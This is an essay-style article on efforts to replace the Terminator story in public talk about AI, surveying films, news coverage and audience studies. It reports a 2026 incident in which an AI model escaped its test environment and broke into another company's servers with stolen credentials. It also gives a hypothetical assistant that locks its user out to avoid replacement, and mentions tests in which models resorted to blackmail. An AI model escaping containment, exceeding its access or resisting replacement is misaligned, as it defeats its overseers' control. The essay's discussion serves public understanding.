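# Replacing the Terminator story in public discussion of AI with concrete positive futures

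## The Terminator story and the case for replacing it

In the Terminator story, an artificial intelligence becomes hostile to humanity and fights it, usually with robots. The story takes its name from James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator* and has since become the standard picture of AI going wrong. Skynet, the AI in the film, is now shorthand for a machine out of control. In July 2026, a model built by OpenAI broke out of its test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. July 22 soon became known as "Skynet Day", as Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported in *James Cameron tried to warn us*.

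Some AI safety campaigners, scholars and technology executives want to replace the Terminator story with a different one. They say the film gives people a false idea of how AI could do harm, obscures more likely problems, and leaves the public unable to describe a future worth having. Others think the film got the most important point right.

### What happens in the films

Skynet belongs to the backstory of the first film. The fictional company Cyberdyne Systems builds it for the American nuclear and air-defence commands. Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, explains that the military trusted the new computers to run everything, that they "got smart", and that Skynet then saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side. It starts a nuclear war, and its machines round up the survivors into extermination camps. When a human resistance led by John Connor is about to win, Skynet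 sends a Terminator, a cyborg that looks like a man, back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother before she gives birth to him. Most of the film follows the Terminator's pursuit of her.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how the war began. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. The system learns at a "geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die.

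The sequel also has material that the popular version usually leaves out. Miles Dyson, the Cyberdyne engineer whose chip will make Skynet possible, learns what his work leads to, helps destroy it and dies doing so. The resistance reprograms a Terminator, the same model as the killer in the 1984 film, to protect the young John Connor. Sarah Connor ends the film hopeful about an unknown future. *Apocalypse Delayed*, Curtin's chapter in an open textbook, claims that most viewers nonetheless remember the apocalypse and the dangerous machines. Curtin offers no audience data, though the way people now use the word "Skynet" fits the claim.

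### The film beside the research

Most people remember four elements of the Terminator story: a machine becomes self-aware, it hates or fears humans, it has a robot body, and it attacks suddenly. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. In their scenarios, this usually starts with misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended.

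The mismatch can be small and ordinary. Suppose an office manager tells a software assistant to keep her calendar free of clashes. The surest way to have no clashes is to have no appointments, so the assistant declines every invitation, including one from her daughter's teacher. It has done exactly what she asked, but her instruction left out most of what she wanted.

A more capable version of the assistant can read her email and change her account settings, and it finds a message telling a colleague that she will replace it on Friday. If the assistant always picks the action that best keeps the calendar clear, being replaced counts as a bad outcome, because it cannot decline invitations once it is deleted. Locking her out of the settings on Thursday therefore scores well. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general pattern, in which the same intermediate steps, such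 as staying switched on and gaining resources, are useful for almost any goal. Real AI systems do not all choose actions in this single-minded way, and it takes experiments to find out how strongly a given system shows the tendency. But the example does not require consciousness, malice or a robot body.

The calendar assistant only has to predict what its actions will bring about and choose among them, which it can do whether or not it has experiences. The moment of self-awareness also matters less in *Terminator 2* than its fame suggests, because the military had already handed over the weapons and taken people out of the decisions.

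Safety researchers disown the element of hatred most firmly. In a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, said that nobody sensible on his side was proposing that machines would spontaneously want to hurt people. Harris called that idea a "cartoon fear". The pseudonymous writer skluug includes the exchange in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and points out that Skynet does not hate anyone either. In the first film it classes people as a threat, and in the second it responds to an attempt to shut it down. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on its crew after they discuss shutting it down, which would endanger the mission. These are fairly good illustrations of instrumental convergence. "Fear" is also roughly accurate if it means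 only that the system treats people as an obstacle.

Skynet is software with hardly any body, and it did not appear on screen until *Terminator Salvation* in 2009. The metal skeleton on the posters is one of its weapons. Cameron came up with the skeleton before the AI. While ill in Rome, he dreamed of a metal torso dragging itself out of an explosion holding kitchen knives, and he set out to write a slasher film around it. An AI system with a network connection can send messages and break into computers without a body. The OpenAI model, for example, got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials.

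Researchers disagree about how suddenly an AI catastrophe would unfold. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have described a fast takeoff, in which a single system quickly becomes capable enough to endanger everyone, and skluug thinks the Terminator film depicts that scenario fairly faithfully. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, has described a slower route in which people come to rely on many AI systems that then fail them. Enfeeblement, the loss of human skills and judgement through growing dependence on machines, would be slower still. The film *WALL-E* (2008) depicts this, and ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) describes the people in it as having passed "all thinking" to computers.

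The film also shows humans and machines fighting a roughly even war, which the humans win. People could not fight such a war against a system far more capable than they are, so skluug suggests that on this point the risk is better described as "worse than Terminator".

### Who wants the story replaced, and why

Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of nuclear weapons, AI and other technologies. When the institute began to talk about AI risk, she recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She thinks the image is wrong, because it leads people to imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul" when actual systems have no malevolence. She also thinks it is unhelpful, because people cannot guard against risks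 they can't imagine or steer towards good futures that nobody has pictured. The institute therefore sponsors contests for inventing such futures.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made almost the same complaint. In December 2023 he said that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo", according to Reason's *The Terminator*, a review of the film. He also admitted that the greatest science fiction he knew was about AIs going rogue. But he explains the problem with the picture differently from Javorsky. In remarks that TweakTown published, he said the biggest misconception about AI is confusion over whether it is a tool or a creature. He said a creature makes a better film plot, but ChatGPT is "clearly a tool", with different risks.

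Altman sells AI, so calling it a tool suits him, but he does not use the description to dismiss every fear. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that AI could make jobs obsolete and that it was worth being honest about it. The distinction between a tool and a creature also fits AI less well than it used to. A chatbot that waits for the next question is fairly clearly a tool, but it is harder to apply that word to an agent that works through a long task unattended and breaks into another company's servers on the way, whether or not anyone wants to call it a creature.

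Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who founded the XPrize Foundation to run technology competitions, is worried about the public's mood. He told Observer that Hollywood has depicted one bleak future after another, naming *The Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror*, and asked why anyone would want to live in them. He expects the resulting fear to cause "social unrest at a significant level". His response is a prize for optimistic films, in partnership with Google. Diamandis grew up on *Star Trek* and credits it with his career, so his enthusiasm is probably sincere, but he has also founded more than 25 companies and a venture fund, and he would lose more than most people from a public backlash against technology.

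Military analysts have also criticized talk of Terminators. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" to describe machines that can make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. Reynolds (2023) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that talk of rivals with Terminators can cause collective panic and make faster weapons development seem like the way to achieve security.

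Other people want to replace the Terminator story because it makes AI look too harmless. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on the subject because listeners think of robots that hate humanity and arrive with guns, and conclude that the whole worry is ridiculous. This is nearly the opposite of Diamandis's concern, and of the view in Reason that the films make people more afraid of AI than they should be. The films could have both effects, on different audiences, but each effect calls for a different replacement. Piper's concern calls for a more accurate account of the danger, while Diamandis wants something closer to reassurance. A film that gave him what he wants could make it even harder for her to persuade people to take the risk seriously.

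### The case for keeping it

The fullest defence comes from skluug, who admits to having "zero relevant expertise". The argument is that people may one day build AI more powerful than themselves, and that this AI may not share their goals. These two possibilities make rogue machines plausible in fiction, and they are also why researchers worry about real ones. Someone who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking whether machines might really exterminate people, not about time travel, and anyone who believes they might should honestly answer yes.

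Most people who reject the comparison, skluug guesses, do so because they don't want to sound as silly as the film. But skluug argues that most listeners find the idea of an AI exterminating humanity silly in itself, and that avoiding the comparison won't change this. An expert who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes something very like it will leave the audience confused or suspicious.

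In one case of this confusion, an attempt to get away from the film made a news report less accurate. Dylan Matthews wrote an article for the news site Vox, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator", based on two of Christiano's scenarios. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant control over resources in general, with command of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

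Fiction can also influence policy. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, together with a real comet impact on Jupiter, with helping to win political support for asteroid defence. ABC News reports that President Reagan watched *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by computer, and asked military leaders how realistic it was, and that early security rules for government computers followed. These are anecdotes, and Ord doubted that the asteroid success would carry over to other catastrophic risks. Skluug's post is persuasive about what *The Terminator* depicts, but its advice on how to talk to the public rests on a guess about audiences, as does the opposing advice.

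Cameron defends not Skynet's motive, as skluug does, but the earlier part of the film in which people hand over the weapons. "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," he joked to CTV News in July 2023, before turning serious. According to BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying*, he named weaponisation as the biggest danger. He described an arms race in which each side builds because the other will, until computers fight too fast for people to de-escalate. In a later interview covered by GamesRadar, he said that decision windows in war may become so short that only a superintelligence could keep up.

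James Cameron himself now describes a different danger from the one in his film. At a summit on AI and robotics, he called the present "a scarier scenario" than the film, and The Blaze reports that he had in mind a system embedded in society that watches people and manipulates opinion. Kellman and Bahr think it unlikely that he meant the original as a warning, given the fever dream that inspired it, and they add that Skynet itself "is not at hand".

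### The argument in four claims

Much of this dispute concerns what communication scholars call a frame, the angle from which a report or story presents a subject. A frame makes some features of the subject prominent and leaves others out, so it can mislead even when every stated fact is correct. For example, a reporter who covers the Hugging Face intrusion as "Skynet Day" may emphasize the machine's revolt over the developer's choice of safeguards.

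The case for replacing the Terminator narrative, put together from its various supporters, comes to four claims.

1. Fiction and journalism favour rogue machines over other ways in which AI could matter.
2. These stories shape what people believe about AI and which futures they can imagine.
3. Attention to a machine revolt draws attention away from likelier risks, an effect known as crowding out.
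4. Concrete positive futures can take the story's place.

These claims need separate evidence, because any of them could be true while the next is false. A count of films and headlines can show that rogue machines dominate, but audiences may enjoy such stories without believing them. People tend to conflate the two parts of the claim about crowding out, which are that risks such as enfeeblement are more likely than a revolt and that concern about one risk reduces concern about another. Even if all these claims were true, hopeful stories might not work any better.

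People also disagree about what counts as a positive future. The Terminator films show a dystopia, an imagined society in ruins or under oppression. The opposite, a utopia or perfect society, is hard to believe in and gives a storyteller little to tell. Some futurists prefer protopia, a future that improves in small steps but still has problems. Scientific American describes a script that comes close to this, a winning entry in a contest that the Future of Life Institute helped set up. It is set in a town where AI serves all residents equally, and the plot begins with a murder.

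## Why films, news reports and stock pictures favour rogue machines

A plot needs something to go wrong, so even the prize-winning script about a well-run AI town opens with a murder. This is one of several pressures that push film-makers towards hostile machines, and journalists share some of them. Even so, films about AI are more varied than their reputation suggests, and most AI news is not about a machine revolt. The Terminator seems to have lasted best in the pictures that editors put above articles.

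### What a plot needs

Much of the thinking on this subject goes back to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in November 2018. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge held four workshops with more than 150 scholars, AI researchers, journalists and artists. The report consists mostly of the participants' informed opinion and contains very little quantitative data.

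Storytelling favours conflict, the participants argued, and film needs physical characters. Software is hard to film, but an actor can play a robot, and the audience can read its face. People also model intelligent beings on themselves and imagine machines doing human jobs, so they picture a metal version of the worker. Neither writers nor audiences could follow the reasons of a machine much cleverer than they are, so writers give it motives that need no explanation, such as fear and revenge.

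A film lasts about two hours, which suits a disaster with a date and a time, like Skynet's awakening at 2:14 a.m. Suppose instead a hospital buys software that reads X-rays slightly better than its doctors do. The doctors check its work less and less, and the hospital stops training new ones to read X-rays. Fifteen years later the software makes a run of mistakes and nobody at the hospital can spot them. This is a serious story about enfeeblement, but it has no villain and no scene in which a hero could have prevented the harm, because every step seemed sensible at the time.

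Even *WALL-E*, a well-known film about human enfeeblement, relies on a rogue machine for its plot. The passengers' dependence on computers is only the setting. The villain is AUTO, the ship's autopilot, which has complete power over the ship's course and which WTOP News compares to HAL in a guide to AI films. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people depend on one vast system for everything, and the crisis comes when it breaks down.

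Writers can treat a happy future in a similar way, as a setting, but they have to find the drama outside the part that is good. Iain M. Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a society run by benevolent AI "Minds", and found many of his conflicts at its borders with other civilisations. The murder in the AI town is a similar source of drama.

Studios spend heavily on each film and look for evidence that an idea will sell, which strengthens the preference for machines that rebel. The Royal Society's report quotes a complaint from Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, that "movies are green-lit based on past movies". *The Terminator* had five sequels by 2019. The report adds that copying past films could also speed up change, since one hopeful hit would give studios a new model. Some funders now back optimistic films in the hope of a similar effect.

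But the hostile machine is not universal. The Royal Society's 2018 press release *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat who befriends a Japanese schoolboy. Japanese writers and animators also need plots, so the demands of drama can't fully explain why Western ones so often choose killer robots.

### How many AI films are dystopian

In 2026 Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technologies at Arizona State University, examined whether AI films are as gloomy as people often say. He assembled 169 films in which AI is central to the plot, made between 1927 and 2026 in 31 countries and 21 languages. His article in Future of Being Human, *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, classes 32 per cent of them as dystopian, 22 per cent as a "continuation", meaning the present with AI added, and 12 per cent as protopian.

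Maynard did the work with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant made by Anthropic. He directed the research and checked it at each step, while Claude, his "not-always-reliable research assistant", did much of the analysis and drew the charts. He warns that the result is not a publication-quality study and that another person might sort the films differently. He put the full list of films online so anyone can check his choices.

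Maynard counts a future as dystopian if people suffer in a world that AI has made worse. He puts films in which AI defeats or displaces humanity altogether in a separate category, supersession. Most people would call both dystopian. Since continuation was the second most common category, supersession cannot account for more than 22 per cent of the films, and the two grim categories together make up between 32 and 54 per cent. It is therefore probably true that most AI films are not dystopian, but the margin could be much smaller than it appears from the headline figure.

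How a film's future turns out is separate from how its AI behaves. A machine may turn on its makers, lose, and leave the world much as it was. Maynard rated the portrayal of AI separately, as a risk, a benefit, neutral or complex, and found risky AI in some of the continuation films. His 32 per cent measures bleak futures, not the share of films with a rogue machine.

Two of Maynard's other findings go against common belief. The dystopian share has fallen over the century while the protopian share has risen, and American films are the least dystopian among the five countries and regions he compared. Japan is one of the five, so this fits poorly with the contrast between Doraemon and the Terminator. But both comparisons divide a small corpus into still smaller groups, and Maynard gives a little-seen independent film the same weight as a blockbuster, though he points out that the blockbuster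 will have far more influence. It may well be that most AI films are not dystopian but the ones people remember are.

### Four hopes and the fears attached to them

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped their themes into four pairs, each consisting of a hope and a related fear. In each pair, the hope becomes the fear if people lose control of the machines.

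In the first pair, people hope for much longer lives and fear losing their humanity. In the second, they hope for a life free of work and fear becoming obsolete. In the third, they hope that machines will gratify their desires and fear that people will then no longer need one another. In the fourth, they hope that AI will give them dominance over others and fear that it will rise up against them. The Terminator story belongs to this last pair, since Skynet is a weapon meant to secure American dominance that then turns on humans.

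Enfeeblement belongs with ease and obsolescence. This is clearest in *Scary Robots* (2019), for which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. They described obsolescence to respondents as the prospect that people "become over reliant on machines" and that machines replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. They then asked respondents who had heard of AI which of the eight ideas they had come across in the media or in conversation.

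| Hope | Had heard of it | Paired fear | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | Inhumanity | 13% |
| Ease | 53% | Obsolescence | 55% |
| Gratification | 16% | Alienation | 20% |
| Dominance | 30% | Uprising | 44% |

More people had heard of obsolescence than of uprising, which is evidence against the idea that the Terminator story crowds out all others. But the wording for obsolescence mixes dependence on machines with job losses and loneliness, and Cave and colleagues admit that they let it overlap with alienation by mistake. Many of the 55 per cent may have recognised the story of robots taking jobs without having heard the worry about lost skills.

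Cave and Dihal argue that hopes for AI "contain inherent instabilities", because the conditions that would fulfil each hope also make a matching fear possible. A positive future meant to replace the Terminator can therefore raise fears of its own. An uprising happens when a weapon fails its owners, but people may become enfeebled because their machines work well. Viewers could take a film about a family at leisure while AI handles everything as an advertisement or as a warning like *WALL-E*.

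### What counts of AI news show

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) examined 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. They found that it had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, including during the decades when the first *Terminator* films came out, although worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown in the later years.

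News coverage of AI since ChatGPT is darker in some places, but it seldom describes a machine revolt. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, drawn from 115 outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, about two-thirds of the total. They then had a model sort the harmful effects into the categories of the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks.

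The most common category was socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes lost jobs and growing inequality. American outlets on the right wrote most about malicious actors, while those on the left wrote most about socioeconomic harm. The outlets gave less attention to harms from the way people interact with AI, which in the repository include overreliance and the loss of human agency. That supports the complaint that news neglects enfeeblement, but it doesn't show that the Terminator story is the cause. The sample also leaves out most paywalled articles, which the researchers could not retrieve.

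In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the lessons taught by 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They compared these with 4,000 articles that turned up in the same search but were not mainly about AI. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each state every article's moral in one sentence, reduce the moral to two or three keywords, and rate the article as negative, neutral or positive.

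The North American articles were notably cautious. Their morals leaned towards words such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", and away from "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation". Greed and exploitation are human failings, so much of this caution seems to concern companies and the people who run them. A reader who took in these lessons would distrust technology firms rather than fear rogue machines like Skynet.

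North American outlets were also negative about most other subjects. According to Piper and Pearman's statistical model, about 33 per cent of North American AI articles were negative, against 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But the figure was about 41 per cent for comparison articles on other subjects in the same North American newspapers, so AI was covered somewhat less negatively than those subjects. North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, and the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers allowed for the general difference in tone. Most of what looks like a particular fear of AI may therefore come from a general habit of reporting bad news.

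These numbers depend on language models reading the news accurately. Human raters judged 96 per cent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 per cent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models agreed only weakly on which keywords were most common. The broad contrast between regions held when Piper and Pearman analysed each model separately and when they left out one newspaper at a time, so it is more trustworthy than the ranking of any single keyword.

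A third group, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), looked for recurring debates in AI coverage rather than tallying risks. *Method, Mind, and Morality* combines a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It describes three debates: how developers should build AI, whether an AI system is a passive tool or something closer to a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. Altman's distinction between a tool and a creature is one version of the debate about minds. The rogue machine has a place in these debates, but they cover much more than the choice between Skynet and a helpful gadget.

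None of these studies counted mentions of killer robots separately, so they can't show how often reporters bring them up. But they make it unlikely that the text of AI journalism is mostly about Terminator-style machines.

### The picture above the article

People who complain about the coverage, including Altman and Javorsky, tend to remember its pictures. The researchers gave their models only the text, so the complaints and the content analyses could both be right.

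An editor can have good reasons to choose a picture of a robot without believing that robots are coming. The editor might have twenty minutes to publish an article about software that schedules hospital beds, with nothing to photograph except a screen full of tables. A stock library offers a humanoid robot that readers recognise as a symbol of AI even at thumbnail size. If the article is about safety, the Terminator's red eyes also signal danger. The Royal Society report describes both the shortage of time and the dependence on advertising, which rewards whatever is familiar and sensational enough to attract attention.

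The Royal Society report calls the Terminator the "image of choice" for many British outlets when they discuss AI safety. Cave and colleagues similarly say that tabloids put pictures of the film's T-800 robot on even fairly harmless AI news, but they cite the Royal Society report for this, and several of the same people worked on both. The report gives no count of pictures, and it lists recurrent images in AI coverage as a subject for future research. Readers of British newspapers will probably find the claim believable, but it is based on expert observation rather than measurement.

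The stock robot also misleads in less obvious ways. According to the report, it usually looks like a white man made of plastic, which repeats an old, racist association of whiteness with intelligence. It also gives AI a body and leaves out the people who build it, sell it and use it. A reader who sees only a robot has no reason to ask which company set up a hospital's software, or who is responsible when it assigns a bed wrongly.

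The abstract for *The AI Story So Far*, a 2017 talk at the re:publica conference in Berlin, complained that coverage kept returning to HAL, the Terminator and *Minority Report* because man against machine is such a basic form of conflict. Sometimes the comparison comes from an official, and even accurate reporting repeats it. Reynolds quotes Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". Reynolds worries that such talk hides the duller military uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence and helping to choose targets. These uses already affect who lives and dies, but they give picture editors no menacing robot to show.

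### Reporters and the incidents of 2026

Reporters had mostly used the Terminator films to illustrate speculation, but in 2026 they began using them to explain actual events. Some adopted the name "Skynet Day" for the July intrusion at Hugging Face. In a guide to AI films published the same month, WTOP News remarked that AI was taking over the world only metaphorically, "for now, at least".

A reporter's choice of film can strongly shape how they talk about AI. In a September radio conversation in *Cineplexity* (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, 2026), three NPR journalists discussed films about killer AI after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies. Scott Detrow chose *The Terminator* and took its lesson to be that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people. He connected the film with AI-guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. He did not think AI was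 anywhere near seizing nuclear silos, but said that serious people discuss steps in that direction.

Geoff Brumfiel, who covers nuclear weapons and AI, chose *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust, uses him to escape and leaves him locked in to die. He was frightened by the discovery at the end that nobody had known what the machine was thinking. He compared this to the "zany" messages that some 1,200 AI agents exchanged around the Hugging Face attack. He said nobody had told the agents to break in, but they had a task and this was how they went about it.

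Brumfiel's comparison is the more useful of the two because in both the film and the incident, people could not predict what the system would do to complete its task. The comparison doesn't depend on machines hating humans or waging war on them. Detrow's focuses more on the people who hand over control, though he also spoke of agents "starting to think about" pushing humans aside, which suggests a motive the incident did not establish. Brumfiel doubted that a Terminator scenario was coming "just yet".

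These examples show that some journalists changed how they used the films. They don't show how common the change was, because the news samples of Allaham, Piper and Anthis and their colleagues all end in 2024. A newer count might find far more rogue machines in the news. If so, part of the reason would be that AI agents had broken into a real company, so Hollywood wouldn't account for the whole increase.

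### Attempts to correct the coverage

The Future of Life Institute has long published a list of myths about advanced AI, with a correction for each. One myth is that people should worry about AI turning evil or conscious. The correction is that they should worry about AI becoming competent while its goals differ from theirs. Another myth is that robots are the main concern, and the correction is that a misaligned intelligence needs no body, only an internet connection. These corrections remove the hatred and the metal body from the Terminator story but leave the conflict between people and a powerful machine. They accurately describe what safety researchers fear, but they are open to skluug's objection that such denials puzzle the audience.

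Better Images of AI, a free picture library that the British non-profit We and AI coordinates, gives an editor with twenty minutes an alternative to humanoid robots and glowing brains. Since 2021 it has offered artists' images of people at work, data, and the physical equipment that AI runs on. Kanta Dihal, who helped to devise the pairs of hopes and fears, co-wrote its guide for people who make and use such pictures. The library does less to meet the need for clicks, since a drawing of a data centre will probably attract fewer than a picture of the Terminator.

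The Royal Society report suggests that reporters and other communicators use images of intelligence without a human body, such as an ant colony, or write about the everyday jobs that AI already does. It advises them to say how confident anyone can be about a prediction, and to look for ways to excite readers without adding to the hype. It also suggests starting from the famous films, showing what is implausible about them and then explaining the real research. The re:publica talk proposed stories in which people work with machines and the conflict comes from elsewhere.

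The report and its Royal Society press release give different reasons for wanting more varied portrayals of AI. The report describes controlling public narratives as "neither achievable nor desirable", and its aim is a wider range of stories and better-informed debate. The press release presents more varied portrayals as a way "to secure public confidence" in AI's potential. People might lose confidence as they become better informed, so campaigners have to decide which aim they are pursuing.

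*Slaughterbots* (2017) replaced the story of rogue machines with another frightening one. The Future of Life Institute made the short film with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It opens with a cheerful executive launching a new product, a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills them with a small explosive charge. Soon unknown attackers are using swarms of the drones to murder politicians and students. The drones do exactly what someone has told them to do, so the warning is about people who would misuse such weapons and governments that might fail to ban them.

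The film dropped the humanoid robot and corrected the Terminator's mistake about motive by leaving out the rebellion. It kept the visible killer and the sudden attack, which is probably why so many people watched it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that the film was still misleading because it ignored the defences that people would build against such drones.

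*Slaughterbots* drew millions of views online, but view counts measure only its reach. A researcher could test the effect of Better Images of AI by counting the robot pictures in samples of articles from before and after 2021, and the effect of the myths list by questioning people who had and had not read it. Nobody appears to have published either test. In 2019, Cave and colleagues listed the effect of alternative narratives as a subject for future research. Among other things, they wanted to know whether stories that let people imagine an active part in developing AI would make them feel less powerless over it, since 62 per cent of their respondents did not think they could influence it at all.

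## What these stories do to beliefs and imagination

In a survey released by the German Informatics Society in June 2019, 76 per cent of Germans aged 16 and over named the Terminator when asked which artificial intelligences they knew from films, books or comics. The Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation, conducted the survey, and *AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis, quotes the figure from the society's press release. The figure shows only that people know the character, and doesn't measure fear. The release's headline also named R2-D2, the helpful droid from *Star Wars*, as one of the two best-known AIs in Germany, and presumably few Germans expect to own a droid like it.

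A story about hostile AI could make people more afraid of AI or more opposed to it, change what they expect to happen, or change what they are able to picture. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a man who has watched *The Terminator* five times may find a machine uprising absurd and use a chatbot every day without worry. But if his daughter asks him what a good world with AI would be like, he may not be able to think of anything beyond a robot that washes the dishes, because he has seen a bad future in detail and nobody has ever shown him a good one.

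### How a film could change minds

The simplest proposed explanation for how these stories affect beliefs is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Someone who hears that AI will help run the power grid may think of Skynet first, and then judge the danger to be large because that image came to mind so quickly.

According to cultivation theory, stories can also change beliefs more slowly, as years of watching television bring a viewer's idea of the world closer to the world on the screen, even if no single film has much effect. The theory first dealt with television as a whole, and later versions deal with one genre at a time, such as crime drama or science fiction.

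The third route is conversation. The sociologist William Gamson treated media content as a resource that people use when they talk, along with their own experience and what friends tell them. Saying "Skynet" saves a speaker a long explanation, and she can use the word to describe a fear she doesn't share. Her listener can learn the word from her without seeing the film.

Each of these routes should leave different evidence. If ease of recall matters most, reminding people of killer robots just before asking about AI should change their answers. If the effect builds up over years, one reminder should change little, but heavy viewers should answer differently from light ones. The use of films as shorthand would show up mainly in how people talk.

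### Comparing people who watch more with people who watch less

Most research on attitudes to AI can't show what caused them. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies from 2011 to 2025 and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, while only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments, in which researchers vary what respondents see. An ordinary survey can show that science fiction fans think differently about AI, but not that science fiction caused the difference. People who already find machines sinister may seek out films about them, or another trait, such as a love of gadgets, may explain both the viewing and the opinion.

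Survey results conflict even on the direction of the link between science fiction and attitudes to AI. Brewer and colleagues (2022) found that people who watched more science fiction tended to be more supportive of AI, and other researchers have found the same pattern for gene editing and robotic space probes. These findings are hard to reconcile with the assumption that dark films give people negative views of technology. David Kirby, who studies science in film, suggests that even a frightening film can make people want a technology because it shows the technology working. He points to *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality that helped create enthusiasm for actual virtual reality.

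*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Nader and colleagues combined an online survey with focus groups of people who create entertainment media. Like Brewer and colleagues, Nader's team found a statistical link between entertainment and what people believe about AI, but neither study shows whether the entertainment came first.

### What happened when researchers varied the words

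The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the first route directly in a 2018 study, which they summarised for the website Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public, but both sides assume that the phrase works.

Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether people objected more to the weapons when a question called them killer robots. They also asked everyone which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this before the weapons questions, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half afterwards.

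Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but this is only a correlation. The most devoted fans were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. This result has better support because the researchers controlled the order of the questions, though it concerns a small part of the sample. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting a machine decide whom to kill.

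This is fairly strong evidence that a quick reminder of the Terminator does not frighten the average person. However, an experiment on 1,000 people can miss a small effect, and this one did not test cultivation, because Americans in both halves of the sample had lived with these films for decades.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried a longer intervention in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Critics of AI coverage often object to language that treats software as a person, such as saying a model "thinks" or "decides". Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned participants to read one of five seven- or eight-page packets of articles and questioned them before and after. They dropped anyone who did badly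 on a reading test, which left 815 people.

Four of the packets explained AI neutrally, two covering language models and two covering recommendation systems. In each pair, one version used human-like wording and the other avoided it. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The fifth packet, which 97 people read, was about danger. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

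The human-like wording made almost no difference. When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 attitudes they measured and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about danger did change opinions. The table shows the average change on five-point scales, with the four neutral packets given as a range.

| What people rated | After the danger articles | After the neutral articles |
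|---|---|---|
| How good AI is for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How well safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that people may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

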